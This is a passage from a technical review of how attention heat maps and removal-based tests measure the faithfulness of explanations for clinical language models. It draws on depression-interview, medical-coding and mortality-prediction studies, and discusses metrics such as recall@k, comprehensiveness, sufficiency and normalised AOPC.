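In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and extended it to two other collections. E-DAIC uses the same interview format with a fully automatic interviewer, and ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers. Developers use a development set to choose a model's settings and keep a test set aside for the final check.

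| Interviews | Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
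| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The Italian result is the most striking, since the Longformer made almost no errors without any of the patients' words. On DAIC-WOZ the effect looks weaker than it did in 2024. The Longformer's advantage from Ellie's words shrank from 0.12 to 0.02 on the development set, and on the test set it did much better with the participants' words. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that uses context may be less prone to the shortcut. The development scores were probably also too high, because the researchers reported the settings that worked best on those same 35 interviews.

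Both studies trained each model on only one speaker's words. Their results show that the interviewer's words can be enough for a prediction, but not that a model trained on both speakers would rely on them. Several published models use both speakers' words, including those by Prakrankamanant and colleagues. In their models, each weight covers a question and its answer, so a high weight on the exchange containing "No, I stopped going" could come from the question about therapy.

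DAIC-WOZ has no relevance labels, but suppose an expert marked ten of a participant's answers as relevant, and a model took the shortcut of relying entirely on four of Ellie's questions. A faithful heat map would rank those four questions first and get a recall@4 of 0. An unfaithful heat map that ranked four of the marked answers first would get 0.40, the highest possible recall with four selections.

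*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to test explanation methods against words known to determine a model's output. A researcher inserts a chosen word into some training texts and sets the labels of those texts by that word. After training, the researcher checks that the word determines the model's output, then counts how often an explanation method ranks it at the top. The calculation resembles recall@k, but it checks for a word the model used instead of sentences experts marked. The result applies to a model with a planted shortcut, though, and the explanation method may do better or worse on the model a hospital uses.

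### Training without the experts' highlights

A model may also not need the text that experts mark, even when it isn't using a shortcut. Metzner and colleagues trained models to identify the primary cancer site from pathology reports, using full reports, reports without the experts' highlights, or the highlights alone. They tested the models on full reports.

| Training text | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, model with added phrase attention |
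|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| Reports without the highlights | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Highlights alone | 0.801 | 0.780 |

Removing the highlighted phrases from the training data barely changed accuracy. It lowered average F1 across cancer sites by 0.014 to 0.018, which suggests that the phrases matter more for rare cancers. The researchers also removed every exact repeat of a highlighted phrase, but a report can state the same finding in other words, so the models could probably still learn the site from the remaining text.

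Metzner and colleagues also measured how much the most attended words overlapped with the experts' highlights in the test reports. For the model with phrase attention, the overlap was similar whether or not the training reports had included the highlights. The overlap score therefore doesn't show whether a model learned from the experts' evidence. It also doesn't show whether either model used the highlights in the test reports, though both could read them.

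The highlights also come from an unusual selection of reports, those where specialists reviewing an automatic coding system disagreed with its first choice. The specialists were explaining why the system should have given a different answer, so their highlights are an odd standard for judging why a model gave the answer it did.

### Sufficient and complete evidence

Expert labels also depend on the instructions the experts follow. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional medical coders to mark the words in MIMIC-III records that justify each code. Coders normally stop when they have enough evidence and ignore equally good evidence later in the record. The team that coded for hospital billing worked this way on 302 hospital stays. A second team, which coded for doctors' fees, marked all the evidence it found in 52 of those stays. The hospital team marked an average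 of 1.2 places per code, while the second team marked 3.4.

One would expect the complete evidence to contain the sufficient evidence. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, using the 118 notes that both teams had annotated. The teams had 331 codes in common, and one set of evidence contained the other for only 55 of them (17 per cent). The two kinds of billing follow different rules, which may explain some of the mismatch. Beckh and colleagues describe their check as one for strict subsets, so the 55 may leave out codes for which both teams marked exactly the same words.

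Even coders on the same team disagreed at first. Cheng and colleagues had two coders from each team annotate the same three records independently. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.53 for the hospital team and 0.24 for the other. One main reason was that the coders had marked the same or similar evidence in different places. After they reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disagreements, alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The coders could therefore reach a consensus, but a model's highlights don't go through such a review.

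Repeated mentions that the coder leaves unmarked can lower the scores. Suppose a discharge summary mentions hypertension in four places, the coder marks one, and the model attends most to another. If only the word with the most attention is highlighted, recall and precision are both 0, even though it is the same word the coder marked elsewhere. If the coder had marked all four, recall would be 0.25 and precision 1.

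If the coder chooses one of the four at random, the highlight has a one-in-four chance of matching it, so the expected recall is also 0.25. Over many codes, the missing labels make recall noisier but don't change its average. Expected precision, however, falls from 1 to 0.25.

Recall becomes biased when coders and models tend to use different parts of a document. Beckh and colleagues found that the hospital team's evidence was mostly near the beginning and end of discharge summaries, while the other team's evidence showed no such pattern. A model that attended to mentions in the middle would score too low against the hospital team's labels.

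Complete labels can penalize a model for not highlighting repeated evidence. If experts mark all four mentions of hypertension in a record, a model that needs and highlights only one gets a recall of 0.25. It would have to highlight all four to reach 1, which clinicians may not want. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, about explanations of a model that predicts death in hospital, and some asked for fewer duplicate highlights. To avoid this penalty, an analyst could group the repeated mentions and count the evidence as found if the model highlights any of them.

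Beckh and colleagues estimated how many apparent misses were real. They highlighted words for two coding models, one of them trained on the coders' evidence, by multiplying attention by a gradient-based score. Where a highlight and the coder's evidence did not overlap in the text, they compared the wording. The two matched in meaning in 46 per cent of these cases for the model trained on the evidence and 53 per cent for the other. The estimate is rough because two authors with basic medical knowledge made the comparison without looking at the context, so "hypertension" in a patient's family history would have counted as a match.

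Some other mismatches are harder to classify. The models highlighted "ACE", a class of blood-pressure drug, for hypertension, and the antiviral acyclovir for shingles. A coder wouldn't normally accept a drug as proof of a diagnosis, because doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions. But if a model relied on the drug, a faithful explanation has to show that.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that an evaluation should allow for several valid explanations and consider the expertise of the people judging them. Comparing a model's highlights with one person's selection does neither.

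### When experts don't know what predicts the outcome

Coders assign a code because the record documents a condition, so their evidence is closely tied to the correct answer. Experts can also recognise the signs that define a depression rating. But when a model predicts death in intensive care, the outcome has not happened yet, and experts have no rulebook for identifying the sentences that predict it.

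Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, compared human and model highlights for this task. A final-year medical student marked the text that pointed to death or survival in 200 cases from MIMIC-III. The researchers ranked the words with attention-based methods that go beyond the raw weights, one of which uses the length of the weighted vector. Agreement was poor even with a lenient rule for matches, with F1 ranging from 0.075 to 0.166 depending on the model and the type of note.

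The top-ranked words still affected the text model's predictions. Masking the top 15 lowered its AUC from 0.80 to 0.73, while masking 15 random words left it at 0.80. A developer who looked only at the agreement score might have discarded a ranking that captured part of what the model used.

The low agreement had several causes. The student often marked a condition only once, while the methods highlighted it wherever it appeared. The student marked "no melena" (no blood in the stool), but the methods highlighted only "melena". They also highlighted words such as "patient" and particular times of day. The F1 score combines all of these into one number, so it doesn't separate repeats, which are a problem with the labels, from a missed "no", which may be a weakness of the model or the explanation.

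Even a careful expert can consider a useful predictor irrelevant. Ravichandran and colleagues removed height and weight from the structured data because these were often missing and filled in with default values. A model trained without them had an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.80, although their medical expert had said that neither affects the task. To explain the difference, they suggest that staff may weigh patients repeatedly to monitor fluid balance. A default value could also be informative because it indicates that nobody recorded a measurement.

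Hospital routines can be informative in the same way. Staff usually collect blood samples early in the morning, so a test at another hour may mean someone was worried about the patient. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time a doctor orders a laboratory test predicts mortality, sometimes better than the result does. The highlighted times of day in Ravichandran and colleagues' study may be noise, but they could reflect a similar pattern.

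The student also estimated whether each patient would survive. Comparing those estimates with the outcomes would indicate how far to trust the student's highlights. If the estimates were no better than chance, agreement with the highlights would be very weak evidence about which text is predictive, let alone which text the model used.

### Why agreement still matters to clinicians

A coder who has to approve a suggested code needs to find where the record documents the condition. A highlight that leads there is useful whether or not the model relied on the highlighted text. Beckh and colleagues assume that guiding the coder to the right part of the text is often enough, and one of their measures allows extra highlighted words within a ten-token window.

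Clinicians also seem to judge explanations by whether they agree with them. One participant in Hou and Wang's survey approved of highlights on "cardiac" and "received CPR", "because my brain thinks those are important too". But 21 of the 32 participants complained that the attention highlights had little relevance to the outcome, and nobody ranked attention first among the survey's four methods.

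A written rationale from GPT-4 was the favourite, with 15 first places. Hou and Wang gave GPT-4 the patient's note and asked for the three best reasons for and against the outcome that a different model had predicted. GPT-4 had no access to that model's workings. Its reasons may be medically sound and may help a nurse think about the patient, but they would seem just as sensible if the other model had relied on something irrelevant, such as the hospital's letterhead.

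Better decisions by users wouldn't show that a heat map reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the heat map would contain no true information about the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

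### Inferences from high and low recall

If recall is well above chance over many interviews, the attention layer can distinguish relevant from irrelevant text. That is a finding about the model, provided nobody trained its attention to match the labels. It doesn't show that the attention weights explain the prediction, because a sentence with a large weight can have an output score near zero.

To get further, an analyst needs separate evidence about how much of the relevant text the model uses. Suppose the expert marks ten sentences, the model relies on ten and the heat map highlights ten. Let r be the share of the expert's sentences that the heat map finds and a the share that the model relies on. The share of the highlighted sentences that the model relied on must then be

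at least r + a − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most 1 − |r − a|

If the model relies on nine of the expert's ten sentences and the heat map highlights only two of those ten, the model used at most three of the ten highlighted sentences. Low recall is then strong evidence that the heat map is unfaithful. If the heat map instead highlights nine of the expert's sentences, the model used at least eight of its highlights. But if we don't know how many of the expert's sentences the model relies on, a recall of 0.2 or 0.9 is compatible with the model having used any number of the highlighted sentences, from none to ten.

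Real models rely on sentences to different degrees, so the calculation is only a guide. It still shows why good accuracy alone doesn't make recall informative. The graph network that read only Ellie's prompts scored 0.88 on the development set, and its value of a was 0 for anything the participants said. Training on the participants' words alone would rule out that shortcut, but the model could still find others in them.

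Without such evidence, low recall may mean that the heat map is wrong, that the model relies on something the expert didn't mark, or that the labels are incomplete. Reading the highlighted sentences that the expert left unmarked will often reveal missing labels, such as a fourth mention of hypertension. But this check can't determine whether the heat map is wrong or correctly shows that the model uses a shortcut. A developer who assumes the heat map is wrong may ignore the only warning that the model relies on the interviewer's words instead of the patient's.

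## What does removing text show that recall@k does not?

Removing text from a model's input shows whether its output depends on that text. Recall@k compares the model's top-ranked sentences with the ones an expert marked. A removal test compares the model's output with and without the text, so it needs no expert labels and works for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Removing text tests whether a model's prediction depends on the highlighted words, which agreement with marked evidence does not measure. On the articles about clinical trials in the ERASER benchmark, attention agreed with the marked evidence far better than random scores did. But when DeYoung and colleagues removed the most attended words, the model's confidence in its prediction hardly changed, and removing random words had the same effect. The model was weak, with an F1 of 0.43 on a task with three possible answers,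 so it may have used little of the text.

### Removal tests, step by step

Leave-one-out gives each sentence the score

f(x) − f(x without sentence i)

where f(x) is the output for the whole text. A text of n sentences takes n + 1 runs of the model.

In input dropping, the analyst ranks the sentences by attention weight, removes the top-ranked one, then the top two, and so on, and plots the model's output after each step. A second curve plots the output when the same number of sentences is removed at random. Almost any model's output will change once enough text is gone, so the analyst has to compare how much faster it changes when sentences are removed by attention weight than when they are removed at random.

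Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both start from a highlighted passage r:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here m is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted. If the model relied on r, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Either can be negative, which means the model became more confident after losing text.

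Attention weights rank words but don't determine how many to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues therefore highlight the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results. The table gives this average, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), for two of their seven datasets. LIME is an explanation method that runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple additive model to the outputs.

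| Ranking | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Trial articles, comprehensiveness | Trial articles, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

Attention did much better than random on both measures for film reviews, but no better than random on either for trial articles. It had lower comprehensiveness than gradients on all seven datasets, yet agreed better with the human highlights on six of them. On those six, the two kinds of score would lead to opposite choices between the methods.

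Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured the correlation across individual texts between overlap with human highlights and success in a removal test. They used three language models and a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, but they would have detected a strong one.

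### Two sentences with the same finding

Suppose a discharge summary mentions hypertension twice, in the medical history (sentence A) and in the discharge plan (sentence B). A coding model gives hypertension a probability of 0.80.

| Text given to the model | Output | Fall from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except A | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Everything except B | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Everything except A and B | 0.35 | 0.45 |
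| A alone | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.02 and B a score of 0.01, so both look unimportant. But removing them together lowers the output by 0.45, fifteen times the sum of the two separate effects. The model relies on information that the two sentences share and can get it from either one. The last row supports this, since the output with A alone is close to the original prediction. Clinical notes often repeat findings, and Edin and colleagues also give hypertension as an example.

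Comprehensiveness can also miss the model's reliance. If attention ranks A first and B second, removing one sentence lowers the output by 0.02 and removing two lowers it by 0.45. The result depends on the cut-off, which is a good reason to average over several. If attention ranks A first and B last, comprehensiveness stays low until nearly all the sentences are removed, even though highlighting A was correct. Sufficiency would show that it was correct, because A alone keeps the output at 0.74.

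Re-ranking the remaining text after each removal also helps. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this because redundancy in the data otherwise interferes with the measurement. In the example, after A is removed, removing B lowers the output from 0.78 to 0.35, so B's leave-one-out score rises from 0.01 to 0.43.

Shapley values average the effect of a removal over every possible order. Removing A lowers the model's output by 0.02 if B is still there and by 0.44 if B has already been removed, which averages to 0.23. The same calculation gives B 0.22, and the two values add up to 0.45, the effect of removing both. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes Shapley values and leave-one-out as different summaries of the model's output on every possible subset of the input. An interview of 20 answers has more than a million subsets, so in practice software has to estimate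 Shapley values from a sample.

When a note repeats a finding, a single score per sentence cannot fully describe how the sentences affect the prediction. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so each should score 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so the scores should add up to 1. An analyst could instead group the sentences that mention the same condition and remove them together.

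### Shortened texts unlike the training data

A discharge summary with half its words missing is out-of-distribution for a model trained on complete summaries, meaning it is unlike the training data. If the model's output falls, the cause may be the unusual text as well as the lost evidence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that removing text caused the change in the model's output, because nothing else about the input was different. But they object that the model was never trained on damaged text, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random starting values, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned. In their simplest example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a blank marker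 then gives the model an input that never occurred in training.

A comparison of five ways to remove words measured how much accuracy two language models lost when random words were removed. Blocking attention to the words and replacing them with a mask token were the two methods that reduced accuracy least. On film reviews, replacing the words' vectors with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token. Deleting the words reduced accuracy by up to 5 points more than blocking attention. A paper that reports comprehensiveness should therefore state how it removed the text.

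Their remedy is to add, for every training text, a damaged copy that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but the models became far more robust to missing words. LIME's comprehensiveness also fell, from 52 to 36 points out of 100 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Apparently, a good part of what had looked like reliance on the highlighted words was an ordinary model's reaction to damaged text.

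Another approach is to retrain the model after each removal. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) masked the words that an explanation method ranked highest in each text, trained a new model on what was left, and repeated the process. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does when random words are masked. They tested four importance measures on eight datasets and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a good result for one clinical model might not carry over to another.

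Retraining solves the distribution problem but tests a different model. The new model may learn to use sentence B because sentence A was removed, even if the original model never used B. The result also describes a whole dataset, so a clinician can't use it to check whether the highlights on one patient's record are right.

Adapting a model once, before the test, at least leaves a single model that an analyst can use to examine predictions for individual patients. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model this way to reduce the problem. Basu and Chakraborty object that such a test describes the adapted model, while a hospital needs to know about the one it runs. This objection does not apply if the hospital runs the model trained with masking, which seems the better plan when masking lowers accuracy by less than one point.

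Basu and Chakraborty leave the model alone and change the input in two ways. They either delete the words outside the highlight or replace them with words from other texts. For one small Llama model on the sentence-pair task, attention's highlights beat random ones 86 per cent of the time with deletion but only 43 per cent with replacement. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of method moved attention across their threshold for positive evidence in five. Deletion more often gave the higher score on short texts, but on long film reviews the pattern reversed for most models. Clinical records are longer still, and replacement has its own risk there, because words from another patient's note could bring in another patient's diagnosis. (Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that indicate a class, but they say that this doesn't remove the risk completely.)

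Removing whole answers from an interview distorts it less than removing single words, because the remaining answers are still normal sentences. But an interview cut from 20 answers to four may be shorter than any in the training data. The early part of a dropping curve is therefore more trustworthy than the rest. It also covers the answers a clinician would see highlighted.

### Unequal amounts of text

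Removing the most attended sentences may change a prediction more than removing random ones simply because the attended sentences are longer. Suppose an interview has 20 answers and 1,000 words, and the four most attended answers contain 400 of those words. Four random answers contain 200 on average, so removing the attended answers takes out twice as much text. A fair control would remove random sets of answers with about 400 words in total. Prakrankamanant and colleagues included random dropping in their depression study but don't mention matching the dropped text for length.

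Basu and Chakraborty keep the top 20 per cent of the words and compare the result with a matched control, 50 random selections of the same size from the same text. If the top words preserve more of the original output than 46 of the 50 random selections do, the win rate is 92 per cent.

A high comprehensiveness score can be uninformative without this control. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw scores with win rates against random selections in 120 tests on the steps of models' written reasoning. In one test, removing the steps marked as important gave a comprehensiveness of 0.86, but those steps beat only 20 per cent of random selections, because removing almost any steps had a large effect. The two methods disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44 per cent of cases, and the raw score was nearly always the more favourable.

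They also correct for the model's output on an empty text. In the hypertension example, the model outputs 0.80 for the full summary and 0.74 when only A is kept, so plain sufficiency is 0.06 regardless of the output for an empty summary. If that output is 0.30, A preserves (0.74 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 88 per cent, of the signal. If it is 0.70, A preserves only 40 per cent.

Some newer tests remove text at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that these tests keep more text for methods with higher average scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, a test keeps half of the words on average. With their squares, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, it keeps only about a third, although the ranking is identical. Huang and Chan raise each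 method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a chosen target, so that the expected amount of text kept is the same for all methods. Raw attention weights sum to 1, so without rescaling, the test would keep an average of one word, however long the record.

### Comparing one model with another

Comprehensiveness also depends on how the model combines its evidence, even when the explanation is perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each have four features, all present. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1.0, and their weights are the true feature importances. Removing the features from largest weight to smallest lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90. The explanations are equally faithful, but the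 second model scores higher because it relies on fewer features.

(This average covers every step of the removal, while DeYoung and colleagues average over five cut-offs. Edin and colleagues also compute sufficiency by removing the lowest-ranked features first.)

Repeated evidence lowers the highest score that any explanation can get when text is removed. Edin and colleagues describe another model with two pairs of features, worth 0.7 and 0.3, in which either feature is enough to contribute its pair's full value. No order of removal can score above 0.6 for this model. If both features in each pair are necessary, the maximum is 0.925. A model that reads records with many repeated findings will be closer to the first case, and its heat maps will look less faithful than those of a model for a less repetitive task.

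Real language models differ just as much. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest achievable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore normalise the score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In tests with twelve models and eight explanation methods, normalising the score often changed which model ranked as more faithful, but rarely changed the order of explanation methods within one model. The ordinary score is therefore probably adequate for comparing attention with gradients on a single model, but an analyst comparing two models needs the normalised one. Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compared models without normalising, including Chrysostomou and Aletras's work on more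 faithful attention.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Twenty answers have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising few. The computation grows with the square of the number of pieces, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. At that rate of growth, a discharge summary of 2,000 tokens would take at least two and a half hours. An interview of 20 answers is much easier, because ranking whole answers needs only about 2,000 model runs per limit.

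### Changes in error and changes in prediction

The depression study's dropping curves plot the model's error, measured against the clinician's rating, rather than its output. *Explaining by Removing* treats these as separate quantities. The change in output shows what the model responds to, while the change in error shows which text makes the model more accurate.

Suppose a clinician rates three patients 10, and removing the most attended answers lowers the model's rating of each by 4.

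| Patient | Rating before removal | Rating after removal | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The root mean square error is 2.58 before and after, even though removing the answers moved every rating by four points. An error curve would be flat, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored those answers. For a very accurate model, the two measures would nearly agree, because any large change would move the rating away from the truth. The models in the depression study were less accurate than that, with an error of more than three points on the overall score even when they had the complete interview.

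Prakrankamanant and colleagues say the test checks how the prediction changes when sentences are removed. Their curves show that removing the answers chosen by the masked model raised the error most. So those answers probably contained information that made the ratings more accurate, but the size of the increase doesn't show how strongly the model relied on them.

The comparison between the ordinary and the masked model is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify which model's predictions each curve shows. If each curve shows its own model's predictions, the masked model starts with a lower error (3.15 against 3.54 in the main results), so its error can rise more. For example, if both models reached an error of 5 after most answers were removed, the masked model's error would have risen by 1.85 and the ordinary model's by 1.46, even if their attention weights ranked the answers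 equally well. If all the curves show one model's predictions, at least one of the rankings comes from a different model, and the test doesn't show whether that ranking is faithful to the model that produced it.

A clearer version would record the average absolute difference between each model's ratings of the full interview and the shortened one. It would compare this with the difference after random removals of equal length, and normalise the result before comparing the two models. It would also record the direction of each change, since removing an answer about good sleep should raise a depression score.

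### Methods designed to measure input importance

If attention has to pass a removal test, one might instead measure the importance of the input directly. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue for this in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They observe that most papers on attention as explanation are meant to show which input words mattered most for a prediction, usually to a developer. For that purpose, they say, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention". Attention weights describe one step of the computation, after the encoder has mixed the words together. Saliency methods, which score each input word by its effect on the output, usually follow the whole path from word to prediction. Jain and Wallace had judged attention by its correlation with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why a developer wouldn't simply use the gradients.

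They also reject convenience as a reason to use attention, since computing gradients takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. They distinguish the gradient alone, which shows how sensitive the output is to a change in the word, from the gradient multiplied by the word's vector, which measures how much the word contributed. Leave-one-out is a similar method. It takes more runs, but an interview of 20 answers needs only 21.

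The main reply is that these methods disagree. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, compared two of them on admission notes from MIMIC-III. Their model was a logistic regression that predicts death in hospital, so they could read each word's true contribution directly from the model. For one patient, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, listed almost exactly the right words. LIME got most of its list wrong, matching the true list only on "intubated" and the stem of "unresponsive", even though logistic regression should be one of the easiest models to explain because it adds up a separate contribution from each word.

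Some saliency methods do worse than attention. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, which keep the highlighted words and remove the rest, 14 of 28 rankings by gradient were worse than random, compared with four of 28 by attention. The gradients often gave the most importance to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a". In ERASER, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness every time, but attention did better on sufficiency on five of the seven datasets. Basu and Chakraborty's tests are closer to sufficiency, so their results don't necessarily conflict with ERASER's.

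Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular saliency method. They acknowledge that some methods are unreliable, that removing words produces unusual inputs, and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense. Because saliency methods disagree, a developer who replaces attention with gradients has to test the gradients on the same model, but the disagreement doesn't make attention any more faithful.

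A removal test isn't neutral in that comparison, because it favours methods that themselves work by removing text. Hase and colleagues had a random search try up to about a thousand selections of words and keep the one with the best score. On sufficiency, the search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, though it used no theory of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is to check whether the scores add up to the total change in output. Shapley values do this by construction, so passing the check is no evidence in their favour.

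Recent work hasn't settled which measure to trust. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited language models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, then checked whether existing measures could tell them apart. All the measures often failed to beat a random baseline. The explanations were written sentences, so the result doesn't apply directly to highlighted text, but nobody appears to have tested comprehensiveness and sufficiency in a comparable way on clinical models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several such measures, still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

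The change in a model's prediction after text is removed is easier to defend than a faithfulness score. If removing two sentences lowers the model's probability of hypertension from 0.80 to 0.35, that is a fact about the model and the shortened record, whichever measure researchers eventually prefer. A developer could show both probabilities to a coder beside the highlighted sentences.

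## In medical coding, do expert agreement and faithfulness go together?

Researchers have tested highlighting methods for both expert agreement and faithfulness on the same medical-coding models, and the two go together only in part. The methods that best matched professional coders' evidence also picked out the text whose removal lowered the models' output most. But other methods did better when the models had to predict from the highlighted text alone.

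### A physician's ratings and trained attention

Mullenbach and colleagues built a model that computes a separate set of attention weights for every code, and they had a physician judge how informative the highlighted snippets were. Many later papers on coding also used attention weights as the explanation and assessed them with human ratings or a few examples. Such ratings apply only to the snippets the raters read, so each new model has to be rated again.

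Researchers can compare any model's highlights with the evidence that medical coders marked in MDACE, a dataset by Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on this evidence. They added a penalty for the KL divergence between the attention weights and the marked words, so the model learned to assign codes and to attend to the coders' evidence at the same time. (Wiegreffe and Pinter had used the same measure to push two models' attention weights apart.) After such training, a high overlap between the model's highlights and the coders' evidence no longer shows that the model found the relevant text by itself.

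Edin and colleagues write that nobody before them had measured the faithfulness of explanations in this field, but Beckh and colleagues cite 2022 work on it by Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze.

### Eight rankings of the same records

Edin and colleagues used a transformer with 131 million parameters, pretrained on medical articles and clinical notes. A final attention layer computes a set of weights for each code. They trained the model on 47,719 MIMIC-III discharge summaries and 181 MDACE records, and tested the explanations on 61 other MDACE records.

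They used five training schemes, with ten random starting points each. These included ordinary training and Cheng and colleagues' training on evidence. The other three were meant to make the model ignore irrelevant words. One penalises large gradients, and another adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors. The last masks about 90 per cent of the tokens and trains the model to give nearly the same output without them.

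For each trained model, Edin and colleagues ranked the tokens by attention and by several gradient methods. One of these, input × gradient, multiplies each token's vector by its gradient and takes the length of the result. They noticed that attention and input × gradient often ranked different tokens highest and rarely made the same mistakes, so they multiplied the two scores and called the product AttInGrad. Like raw attention weights, AttInGrad can't show that a word counted against a code.

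The comprehensiveness score is the average share of the original output lost when up to 100 of the top-ranked tokens are masked. The sufficiency score is the average share lost when everything except those tokens is masked. The table shows the results for ordinary training, with standard deviations across the ten runs.

| Ranking | Recall@5, per cent | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
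|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 44.9 ± 3.0 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |
| Attention | 40.3 ± 5.9 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
| Attention × its own gradient | 38.4 ± 5.6 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.1 ± 3.6 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| Input × gradient | 36.9 ± 1.3 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 36.1 ± 1.5 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| Attention rollout | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
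| Random | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |

(Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the text with a blank one. The first adds up gradients along a path between the two, and the second traces the difference in output back through the network.)

In the top six rows, methods that agree more with coders tend to do better on one measure of faithfulness and worse on the other. Recall@5 has a rank correlation of 0.77 with comprehensiveness, so the methods that agree with coders tend to find tokens whose removal affects the prediction. Its rank correlation with success on sufficiency is −0.77. Attention ranks second of the six on recall@5 and comprehensiveness, and last on sufficiency. With only six methods, several of them closely related, these correlations are weak evidence of a general pattern.

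Edin and colleagues interpret a high sufficiency score as a sign that a method has ranked many important tokens too low. By this account, the tokens that attention ranks highest do affect the model's predictions, but so do others that it ranks too low.

Attention rollout has almost no agreement with coders at the top of its ranking, yet its comprehensiveness is thirteen times that of random scores. This is partly because recall@5 covers only five tokens while comprehensiveness covers up to a hundred, so a ranking can have the wrong tokens in the first five places and still have useful ones in the next ninety-five.

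The table omits leave-one-out and LIME because Edin and colleagues ran them on only one of the trained models and report only their agreement with coders. LIME took about 45 minutes per record on a fast graphics processor. Its recall@5 was 41.0 per cent, compared with 41.6 for attention in the same model and 36.1 for leave-one-out.

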